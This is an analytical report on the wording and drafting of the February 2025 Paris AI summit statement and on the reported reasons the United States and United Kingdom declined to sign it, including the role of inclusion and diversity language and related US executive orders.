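# The wording of the 2025 Paris AI summit statement and the objections of the United States and the United Kingdom

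## The Paris statement and how it was drafted

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is a non-binding, six-paragraph text about how countries should develop and govern AI. The French presidency published it on 11 February 2025, at the end of the two-day AI Action Summit in Paris, and listed 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom took part in the summit but did not sign. Both had signed the main texts of the two earlier summits in the series, which the UK had started, so their absence from the list got more attention than the statement's contents.

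Much of the argument since then has been about particular words, especially "inclusive" and "sustainable", and whether they really prevented the United States and the United Kingdom from signing. It therefore helps to know exactly what the text contained and when the disputed words were added during drafting.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and with the harm that could come from misusing or losing control of them. South Korea and the UK co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. A small group of leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, with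 an annexed Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. A day later, ministers from a larger group agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government (2024) reprinted these texts together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*.

| Text | Date | Agreed by | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both |
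| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Both |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Both |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Neither |

China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but is on neither of the Seoul lists. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the event, so a country can still join after a summit has ended.

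France described its plans for the third summit in a paper for EU ministers, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), dated 26 November. The summit was to cover public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron had put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge of the preparations. Five thematic envoys under her worked on proposals with groups of officials, companies, researchers and civil society organisations. The paper lists three possible main results: a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, better information, standards and investment for environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance.

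Two of those headings were "open and inclusive AI" and "sustainable AI". France had therefore settled on the two adjectives in the later title about eight weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so it did not choose them in response to his policies.

### The six paragraphs

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the English text with the list of signatories. The first paragraph identifies the statement's "we" as participants from over 100 countries, including governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Far fewer countries signed the statement than attended the summit. The participants say they aim to advance the public interest and bridge "digital divides", the gaps in access to technology between and within countries, by speeding up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals for 2030 that UN members adopted in 2015. They name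 three principles for their work: science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models that comply with each country's own rules) and policy standards.

In the second paragraph, the signatories stress the "diversity of the AI ecosystem" and describe the summit's approach as open, inclusive and multi-stakeholder, meaning that companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. This approach is meant to make AI respectful of human rights, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The signatories add that developing countries urgently need help to build their own AI capacity.

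The third paragraph takes up about half of the statement. It opens with a roll-call of existing international work on AI, from UN General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact (the UN agreement of September 2024 that includes plans for AI governance) to the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20. Six priorities follow:

- wider access to AI, so as to reduce digital divides
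- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with regard to international frameworks
- conditions in which innovation can thrive, without concentration of the market
- uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth
- AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"
- stronger international cooperation, to promote coordination in international governance

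The statement attaches three quite different deliverables to these priorities. The first is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is meant to support public and private projects in areas such as data, model development, auditing, computing power and training. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the French presidency's English release, lists in a footnote nine countries that were already founding members at the time of the summit: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

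The signatories note that they discussed AI and energy for the first time at one of these summits, and they welcome an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency. On jobs, they only recognise a need for more shared knowledge, which a network of observatories would supply. The statement attaches no sum of money or deadline to any of the three items.

In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories call for inclusive dialogue and for a "global reflection" on many issues, including safety, sustainable development, innovation, human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both outlined in the Global Digital Compact.

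The fifth paragraph, on trust and safety, is three sentences long. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and say they will keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a policy term for the accuracy and reliability of public information. The sixth paragraph mentions later meetings in 2025, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China.

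A footnote to the title limits the statement to civil uses of AI, so it does not cover military AI. According to the footnote, this limit follows the practice of the earlier summits.

The Élysée's French translation of the English statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), helps clarify some of the vaguer terms. It translates "open" in the second priority as *ouverte à tous* (open to all), which suggests access for everybody more than published model weights or code. It translates "gender equality" as equality between women and men.

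### What a signature meant, and who gave one

The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", which creates no legal duties. Signing did carry a small political commitment, since other governments could later cite the text against a signatory. But the statement mostly uses mild verbs, with signatories acknowledging, recognising, noting and looking forward. Their firmest undertakings are to help start the two UN bodies, which the General Assembly had already endorsed in the Global Digital Compact, and to continue work on information integrity and transparency.

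Endorsing the statement committed governments to little, and they could do so without joining its main deliverable, the Public Interest AI Platform. Italy voted for the EU's endorsement but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the platform, because too few details were available. Its declaration is annexed to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The choice of "statement" over "declaration" is thin evidence of deliberately lower ambition, although an analysis from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reads it that way. The ministers in Seoul had also issued a "statement", and the Élysée's French version of the Paris text has *Déclaration* in its title.

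Accounts differ on the number of signatories, partly because the French presidency published two different lists on the same day. Its French translation lists 58 states plus the EU and the African Union Commission, making 60 names, and the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada matches it. The English release from the Élysée has 73 numbered lines. It lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, leaving 57 distinct states. The other 15 lines are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the consumer federation BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. The list of 58 states looks like the corrected one. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), which appeared on the day the statement was published, also gives that figure. The 58 include all 27 EU members, which make up nearly half of the states.

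Other sources give different totals. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counts 61 "countries and regional blocs". Reporters Without Borders, in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, counts 62 signatories, and the trade magazine HCAMag, in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, counts 64.

Late signatures probably explain part of the spread in the totals. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that, according to the Élysée, more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. That is three more countries than on 11 February, but the total does not show which three.

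Of the 29 participants at Bletchley, 23 signed the Paris statement. The six missing from the list of 58 states are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, all of which had also joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement. A country's absence does not necessarily mean that it refused, since its government may have sent nobody with authority to sign, or may have been slow. But the US and the UK were not quite as alone as the headlines suggested, at least among the countries involved from the start.

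### The drafts

The earliest known version was much more ambitious than the text that leaders saw in Paris. Frank Hersey, a reporter for MLex, a news service that covers regulation, saw a draft closing statement in December 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that the organisers hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance. They also expected a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group with ties to the OECD) and the network of national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

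None of that reached the final text. Hersey (2025) reports in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that by 4 February the drafters had made further cuts to the language on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance, and had given the UN more prominence and the OECD less. In an article published after the summit, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, Hersey (2025) reports that an early draft committed participants to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the published text they only "note" those commitments. The drafters also removed the reference to the work of the safety institutes' network.

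The drafters had made the large cuts by the end of January, as a complete draft dated 30 January shows. In that draft, the participants already only "note" the voluntary commitments, and neither the safety institutes nor the new forum is mentioned. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), an article in a newsletter on AI policy, reproduced the draft in full before the summit, along with complaints from several experts about how little it contained on AI risk and a forecast that US officials would probably not sign. Business Recorder (2025), drawing on Reuters, confirms that a draft circulated on 30 January.

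European Union records give the best dates for the final weeks of drafting. The European Commission needed the member states' consent before it could endorse anything on the EU's behalf. On 2 December 2024 the Council authorised it to negotiate, and the Commission brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January. The Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January, so member states were still proposing changes a day after the date on the leak. On 4 February the Commission submitted what it called the final version, which the Council of the European Union said had been revised to reflect the delegations' feedback.

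The last stage was quick. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 5 February, gave governments until noon the next day to answer yes or no. The Council extended the deadline twice and closed the procedure at 19:09 on 6 February, with every delegation in favour. On 7 February it recirculated the text in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The only change it mentioned was "a minor update in the title".

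Apart from a few changes, the leak, the Council's copy of 7 February and the published statement match almost word for word. The number of countries present, "XX" in both drafts, became "over 100". The Council's copy has the footnote on civil uses, and the Élysée's release adds two more, one listing the platform's founders and the other tying "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003. All three versions have "countries frameworks" without an apostrophe and "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters must have meant "through". These shared mistakes suggest that nobody seriously edited the English after 30 January.

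The phrases that reporters and commentators later picked out as objectionable were already in the leaked draft, and they did not change in the twelve days before publication. Both versions have "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title and the body. Both also refer to the diversity of the AI ecosystem, gender equality and the UN, focus on open AI models, and give priority to international governance. If American or British officials asked for any of these phrases to be removed in those twelve days, they were refused. They may never have asked, or they may have asked earlier and already won what they could, and the drafts do not show which.

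One substantive sentence differs, in the fourth paragraph. In the Council's copy, the participants say they have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leak and the published statement, they instead "take notes of" efforts and discussions in international forums where AI governance comes up. A mapping would have meant compiling an inventory of who does what, whereas taking note involves almost no work. Neither sentence obliges a signer to do anything.

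The wording of 30 January is absent from the version of 7 February but appears again in that of 11 February. Both the leak and the published text mistakenly say "take notes" instead of "take note", so the final editors must have returned to the January sentence or kept it throughout. The mapping sentence may have come from the EU's own discussions and stayed only in the EU's copy. If so, the member states voted on 6 February for a sentence that the summit did not adopt, since the Council reported that only the title changed after the vote. The record does not show who asked for either wording, or that the return to the January sentence was a concession to Washington or London.

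## What each government said and what was reported

The drafts do not show who objected to what, so the reasons have to come from the two governments' public statements and from what people near the talks told reporters. The British government gave a reason within hours and has repeated it several times. The American government gave none, and most current accounts of its objections seem to come from a few press reports, hardly any of them with an identifiable source.

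### The American silence

Pineau and colleagues reported on the day of the refusal that the United States "did not immediately explain" it. Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit* reported a day later that there was still no official explanation. No named American official appears to have offered one since.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at the next summit in the series, in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he urged countries to reject global governance of AI because "bureaucracies and centralized control" would spoil the benefits of adopting it. This makes it more plausible that the United States objected to the Paris language on governance. But the press release does not mention the Paris statement, and a position taken in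 February 2026 is weak evidence of the American reasons in February 2025. Kratsios also warned that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI, a concern close to the first of the six priorities in the Paris statement.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance represented the administration in Paris and addressed the other leaders on the morning of 11 February. Because the speech came within hours of the refusal, many people have treated it as the American explanation.

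Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) is a transcript of the speech, which lasted about fifteen and a half minutes. Vance began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, and then made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US wanted to be the preferred partner of other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
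- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
- The administration's AI policy would favour workers and create jobs.

The part on regulation was mainly about Europe. Vance complained about the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He blamed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for endless compliance costs for small firms. He objected in particular to rules on misinformation, arguing that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also criticised friendly countries for deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids.

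Vance's example of bias was a Google image generator that had produced a black George Washington, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of the report in The Times. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* covers his remarks on authoritarian governments at length. He warned that these governments subsidise cheap technology, from CCTV to 5G equipment, and that buying it lets them into a country's information infrastructure. He did not name China, but most reporters thought he meant it.

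Vance did not mention the statement while setting out the four points, and none of the press accounts that quote the later passages of his speech reports a remark about it. Some outlets made their own link between the speech and the US refusal to sign. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, asked why the US had declined and answered with quotations from the speech. Al Jazeera did much the same, right after noting that there was no official explanation.

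Vance's speech is a reasonable basis for guessing the administration's general attitude, but a poor guide to which words in the statement caused trouble. Most of what he attacked was binding European law, whereas the Paris statement is not binding. He also did not reject international rules altogether, but asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. His passages on bias and misinformation come closest to the disputed text, but he did not explicitly connect them to "inclusive" or "information integrity".

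Vance's warning about authoritarian partners suggests that Washington may also have declined to sign because it did not want its name next to China's. The Times reported that Vance walked out of a dinner hosted by Macron in protest at Chinese comments. But nobody who described the talks to reporters is quoted as giving China's signature as a reason. The US had also signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, although under President Biden.

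### What reporters heard about the American objections

The American complaints were public before Vance spoke. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* dates them to before Politico's interview with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, on Monday 10 February.

The Times made the most specific claim in its report the next day. It quoted the statement's phrases "open, inclusive, transparent [and] ethical", "sustainable for people and the planet" and "taking into account international frameworks", and stated as fact that the US had pushed for the removal of "such language". The Times may have had a good source, but it did not say how it knew, so readers cannot judge. The claim is also imprecise, because the first phrase contains several adjectives and The Times did not specify whether the US objected to all of them or only to "inclusive".

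The Financial Times had a better-placed source, an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks over the text. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of the newspaper's report, cites the official as saying that language around multilateralism (cooperation between governments, usually through bodies such as the UN) had put the Americans off. The official spoke anonymously about another government's motives, and the article does not report them naming a particular phrase. The article then mentions that the statement made coordination in "international governance" a priority, but the reporters may have chosen that example themselves.

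A third account differs from both. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls an earlier Times report from the first day of the summit. According to that report, the US had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The word "inclusive" is not on that list, and the newspaper's account a day later does not mention existential risk.

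The published statement leaves out existential risk but still mentions the UN and keeps the passage on energy. If Washington did set those three conditions, it got only the one the hosts were already inclined to grant. When Transformer published the leaked draft, it noted that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction". The omission is therefore weak evidence of American pressure.

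Other accounts are less direct. heise's *AI summit in Paris* relays a Politico report that the stumbling block was the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025) summarises a Reuters report that a source close to the organisers had expected the US to abstain because it resisted strict regulation. The summary wrongly says that Vance represented the Biden administration, so its other details need some caution. CSIS wrote that the US had "reportedly chafed" at the focus on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the language on diversity and inclusivity was widely speculated to be part of the reason.

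| Account of the US objection | Inclusion or diversity | Sustainability or environment | UN, multilateralism or international frameworks | Existential risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times, 10 February, relayed by RUSI | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Newspaper report, second-hand |
| The Times, 11 February, copied by Storyfa | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Newspaper assertion, no source given |
| Financial Times, copied by Unique Tokens | – | – | Yes | – | Unnamed official present at the talks |
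| Politico, relayed by heise | Yes | Yes | – | – | Newspaper report, second-hand |
| CSIS | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Summary of what others reported |
| RUSI, in its own words | Yes | – | – | – | Speculation, labelled as such |

The basis of each claim matters more than the number of rows, since the later accounts probably repeat the earlier ones. Only the objection to multilateral language is supported by the account of someone who was at the talks. The objection to "inclusive", which became the best known, rests on an unsourced sentence in The Times and on Politico's report, followed by commentary. It could still be true, because the language on diversity and inclusivity ran against the new administration's priorities, as Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out, but stories that are plausible in this way also tend to spread without anyone checking them.

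In the week before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, commented on the leaked draft for Transformer. He thought that if the final text was similar, signing would not be in the interests of the new US administration, and that in that case the UK should "strongly consider" declining as well. Both governments later declined to sign.

Transformer's article cited the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" as reasons to doubt that the United States would sign. In the remarks it quoted, Bradley instead complained that the draft was full of platitudes and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Bradley's forecast is therefore not evidence about those three words. Because Bradley was not speaking for either government, the forecast shows only that an informed outsider could see the problem from the draft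 several days before Vance's speech.

### The British explanation

On the Monday, Kyle told Politico that the UK "was in negotiations" and engaging fully with the French, according to City AM. On the Tuesday, the prime minister's spokesman at first refused to discuss "live" talks and said only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interest, The Independent reported.

By late afternoon the UK government had explained its decision more fully. Downing Street's short explanation, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), was that the text did not reflect "the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". In a longer version, which the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also carried, the government said the declaration did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not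 sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" and the challenge that AI poses to it. The government added that it agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

That evening Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said more casually that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

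The two complaints are the best-documented reasons on either side, since ministers later repeated them to Parliament. The science minister, Lord Vallance, gave them in almost the same words in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 26 February (Vallance, 2025). The questioner also asked whether the government intended to suggest amendments, and Vallance mentioned none.

In a second written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 7 March, Clark (2025) wrote that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. This shows that British officials did negotiate over the wording, which the drafts had left unclear. It is consistent with the Reuters report summarised by PYMNTS, in which a British government source cited specific language that the UK had been unable to change. The same source noted that the approach in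 Paris differed from that of the 2023 summit at Bletchley.

Neither Clark nor the anonymous source identified the language, and members of the House of Lords tried to find out what it was. In a debate on 29 April, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025), Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government was going backwards after Bletchley and Seoul. Vallance denied it and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Baroness Kramer, also a Liberal Democrat, then asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". Such a letter would be the best evidence of what the British government objected to, but none appears to be public.

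The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked again on 7 July, in a debate that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. The minister, Baroness Twycross, also promised a letter, and this one is public. In it, Twycross (2025) repeated the February statement nearly word for word and did not name any phrase the government objected to. More than five months after the summit, the government's account had stayed consistent but become no more specific.

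### Too vague or too restrictive

The Financial Times reported a different British complaint. One person close to the government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", according to the copy of the article at Unique Tokens.

The anonymous source's complaint that the text was too restrictive is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it lacked clarity. A text that is unclear about governance needs more detail so that a government can tell what it would be agreeing to. A government that finds a text too restrictive already understands it well enough and wants the wording loosened or cut. More detail on global governance might well have pleased Downing Street's spokesman and made the anonymous source unhappier.

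Both complaints could still be true of different passages. The phrase "opportunity and security" allows for this, because a worry about opportunity could mean that some part of the statement seemed likely to hold back the industry. But the details the spokesman gave were about governance and national security, and nobody has said on the record what in the statement would have limited opportunity.

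The official version deserves more weight because the government has defended it in Parliament and can be held to it. The anonymous remark is only two words from a person whose role is unknown, though such remarks can be more candid than prepared lines.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the UK government disagreed with. The Times reported that Birtwistle compared the refusal to sign with the government's assurance a week earlier that it wanted people to use AI responsibly and in line with society's values.

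Both official complaints were about things the statement lacked, which partly explains why a search for an offending phrase would find nothing. Baroness Kramer's question has the same difficulty, since the British may have wanted to add words more than to remove them. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had independently called on countries not to sign because it considered the declaration vague and unambitious.

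Still, gaps are an odd reason to reject a text that the government mostly agreed with. Britain could have signed and still said more about national security elsewhere, and it did sign a separate agreement on cybersecurity at the same summit. Either the gaps mattered more to British officials than they said publicly, or they had another reason as well.

Tim Flagg, chief executive of UKAI, a trade association for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a sign of a more pragmatic approach. He told the BBC that it was hard to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. But the government never objected to the language on sustainability, and cited its signature on the summit's sustainability agreement as proof of good faith.

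### Whether London followed Washington

People also suspected that the United States had influenced Britain's decision not to sign. Flagg had also welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners, and The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". heise relayed reports that the British government saw little sense in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the United States. heise did not identify the outlets or their sources.

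The British government repeatedly denied siding with the United States. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesman told reporters on the day, according to LBC. When asked on Sky News the next morning whether Britain had sided with the new administration, Alex Norris, a communities minister, replied, "That's not how we make decisions", as quoted in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best for British* (2025).

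The prime minister's spokesperson went further than a denial required, telling journalists that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position", City AM reported. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the American objections had been in the press since the day before, when Kyle called the US an "unignorable force" in his interview with Politico. The spokesperson may only have meant that Washington had not formally given its reasons to London.

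The Times reported that Kyle promised on the Monday that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please the Americans, and that it would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those from US companies. This slightly supports the denials, because Britain was not giving way to Washington on everything that week. But withholding a signature from a non-binding statement would also have been a small concession for good relations, much smaller than changing domestic law.

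If the reports about the US are right, the two governments wanted to move the text in opposite directions. Britain asked for more on national security and a clearer account of global governance, while the US, according to the Financial Times, thought the text already had too much multilateral language. This makes it less likely that Britain was simply copying US objections to the wording, although it could have had real complaints and still have signed if the US had. CSIS concluded that the two countries refused "for very different reasons". It took Britain's reason from the government spokesperson's statement, but relied on other people's reports for the US reason.

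## Inclusion, diversity and gender equality

Commentators linked the American refusal to sign the Paris statement to the word "inclusive" more than to any other word in the text. It is the first adjective in the statement's title and resembles the last word of "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), the name for programmes on race, sex and other group differences that President Trump set out to end in January 2025. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* mentions Trump's criticism of DEI right after reporting the refusal. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unsurprising that the administration would decline a commitment to "more inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI", because it blacklists these terms.

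Tennison added the word "equitable", but neither it nor "equity" appears in the statement. This small slip suggests that people readily read the statement as a DEI text once they had seen one or two of the associated words.

### Where the words appear

The word "inclusive" appears five times in the statement (counting the title), "diversity" twice, and "inequalities" and "gender equality" once each. The table lists every use of these terms in the English text that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The last column is an interpretation, since the statement defines none of them.

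| Place | Wording | What it describes | Most likely sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence" | AI | Access to AI |
| Paragraph 2 | "diversity of the AI ecosystem" | The AI sector | Variety of suppliers |
| Paragraph 2 | "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" | The summit | A seat in the discussion |
| Paragraph 2 | "narrow the inequalities" | Gaps in AI capacity | Access for poorer countries |
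| Paragraph 3 | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical" | AI | Access to AI |
| Paragraph 4 | "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Talks on governance | A seat in the discussion |
| Paragraph 4 | "gender equality" | A topic for reflection | Equal treatment of women and men |
| Paragraph 4 | "linguistic diversity" | A topic for reflection | Variety of languages |
| Paragraph 6 | "a sustainable and inclusive AI" | AI | Access to AI |

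Access is the main theme. The signatories mention "digital divides" three times, once in the first of their six priorities. "Inequalities" appears in the same clause as help for developing countries to build AI capacity, so it probably refers mainly to gaps between countries, though it could also cover gaps between rich and poor people within a country.

The statement twice uses "inclusive" to describe who takes part in discussions. Computer Weekly noted that critics had faulted both earlier summits for a lack of inclusivity. According to CSIS, the British hosts capped the Bletchley meeting at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 participants. CSIS calls the Paris text the most inclusive of the series, meaning that more countries signed it.

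"Diversity of the AI ecosystem" is vaguer. It most likely means that many different companies, public bodies and research groups should be able to build AI, since the signatories also want to avoid "market concentration". The American delegation partly sympathised with that aim. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that Vice President JD Vance had complained in Paris about large incumbents asking for rules that keep out competitors.

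The other use of "diversity" refers to languages, and neither use refers to the make-up of a workforce. The passages on jobs cover training, productivity and working conditions, but not whom employers should hire or promote. The statement does not mention race or ethnicity.

The statement lists "gender equality" between the protection of human rights and linguistic diversity, among many other matters for a "global reflection". The signatories only "underline the need" for that reflection. They set no target or quota for women in AI and promise no programme.

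The title, the second priority and the closing line are harder to interpret, because in all three "inclusive" describes AI itself. Inclusive AI could mean AI that everyone can use, or AI whose developers have tried to make it represent different groups fairly in its answers and images. The rest of the statement supports the first reading. But if "open" already means open to all, as in the Élysée's French translation, "inclusive" should add something else. This argument is fairly weak, since diplomats often use overlapping adjectives. Still, a suspicious reader could find the second meaning in the text without distorting it much.

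### The American orders

Trump signed two of the relevant orders on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the statement came out. The White House's *Executive Order 14151* (2025) describes DEI as a name for "illegal and immoral discrimination programs". It gave federal agencies sixty days to end DEI offices, equity plans and related grants and contracts, as far as the law allowed, and told them to leave DEI out of hiring and performance reviews. The order applies to federal staff, contractors and grantees, and does not mention AI or international statements.

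Trump wanted DEI programmes ended "under whatever name they appear", and he told agencies to report any that had been "misleadingly relabeled". Officials were supposed to judge programmes by what they did, whatever they were called. By that test, a text about access to AI in developing countries does not become a DEI programme because it uses the word "inclusive". In practice, though, an order to look for disguised programmes also gives officials a reason to be wary of mild-sounding words.

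In the second order of that day, the White House's *Executive Order 14168* (2025), Trump made it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female. He ordered officials to write "sex" and not "gender" in federal documents when they administer or enforce distinctions based on sex. Agencies also had to withdraw messages that promote "gender ideology", his term for replacing biological sex with a person's own sense of gender.

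The wording "gender equality" therefore clashes more directly with an American order than "inclusive" does, although the order's rule, read strictly, does not cover an AI statement that makes no distinctions between the sexes. An American official would probably still have noticed the phrase, so it is odd that none of the main press accounts of the US objection mentions it. Either the Americans did not mind one item in a long list, or the reporters' sources knew less about the details than the stories imply.

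Three days later, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which says that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not explain what counts as ideological bias, and it does not mention DEI, diversity or inclusion. Tasioulas and colleagues suggest that some people might regard the Paris call for inclusive AI as a form of ideological bias, but they do not report that any American official held this view.

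### The later order on "woke AI"

Trump became more explicit on 23 July 2025, more than five months after the summit. In the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", he called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI" and listed what it includes "in the AI context":

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how models represent race or sex in their outputs
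- building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

His examples included an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. He responded by letting agencies buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. He added that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

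All four items are about how a model handles race and sex. None of them covers programmes to bring computing power or training to poorer countries, a wider choice of suppliers, or better support for minority languages. The second item, however, is close to the other possible meaning of "inclusive AI", in which developers adjust a model to represent different groups. The order is only indirect evidence about Paris, because it shows how the White House defined the term in July, not what American negotiators had in mind in February.

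The order is still in force. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by White House budget director Vought (2025), told agencies to write the order's two principles into new contracts for language models. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which followed "ideological dogmas" in Trump's version, but it does not change the order itself.

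In the autumn of 2026, agencies were still working out how to apply the order. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, had removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of its standard contract clause. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Two weeks later, the Pentagon sent its buyers sample contract language and told them compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

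### The argument from DEI to the refusal

Commentators rarely spell out how DEI explains the refusal, but their argument seems to be:

1. The Trump administration opposed diversity, equity and inclusion.
2. The Paris statement promotes inclusion and diversity.
3. Therefore the statement conflicted with the administration's policy.

Both premises are true as worded, but the conclusion follows only if "inclusion" and "diversity" mean the same thing in each, and mostly they do not. Logicians call this mistake equivocation. An easy way to check is to replace the ambiguous word with one of its meanings and see whether both premises are still true.

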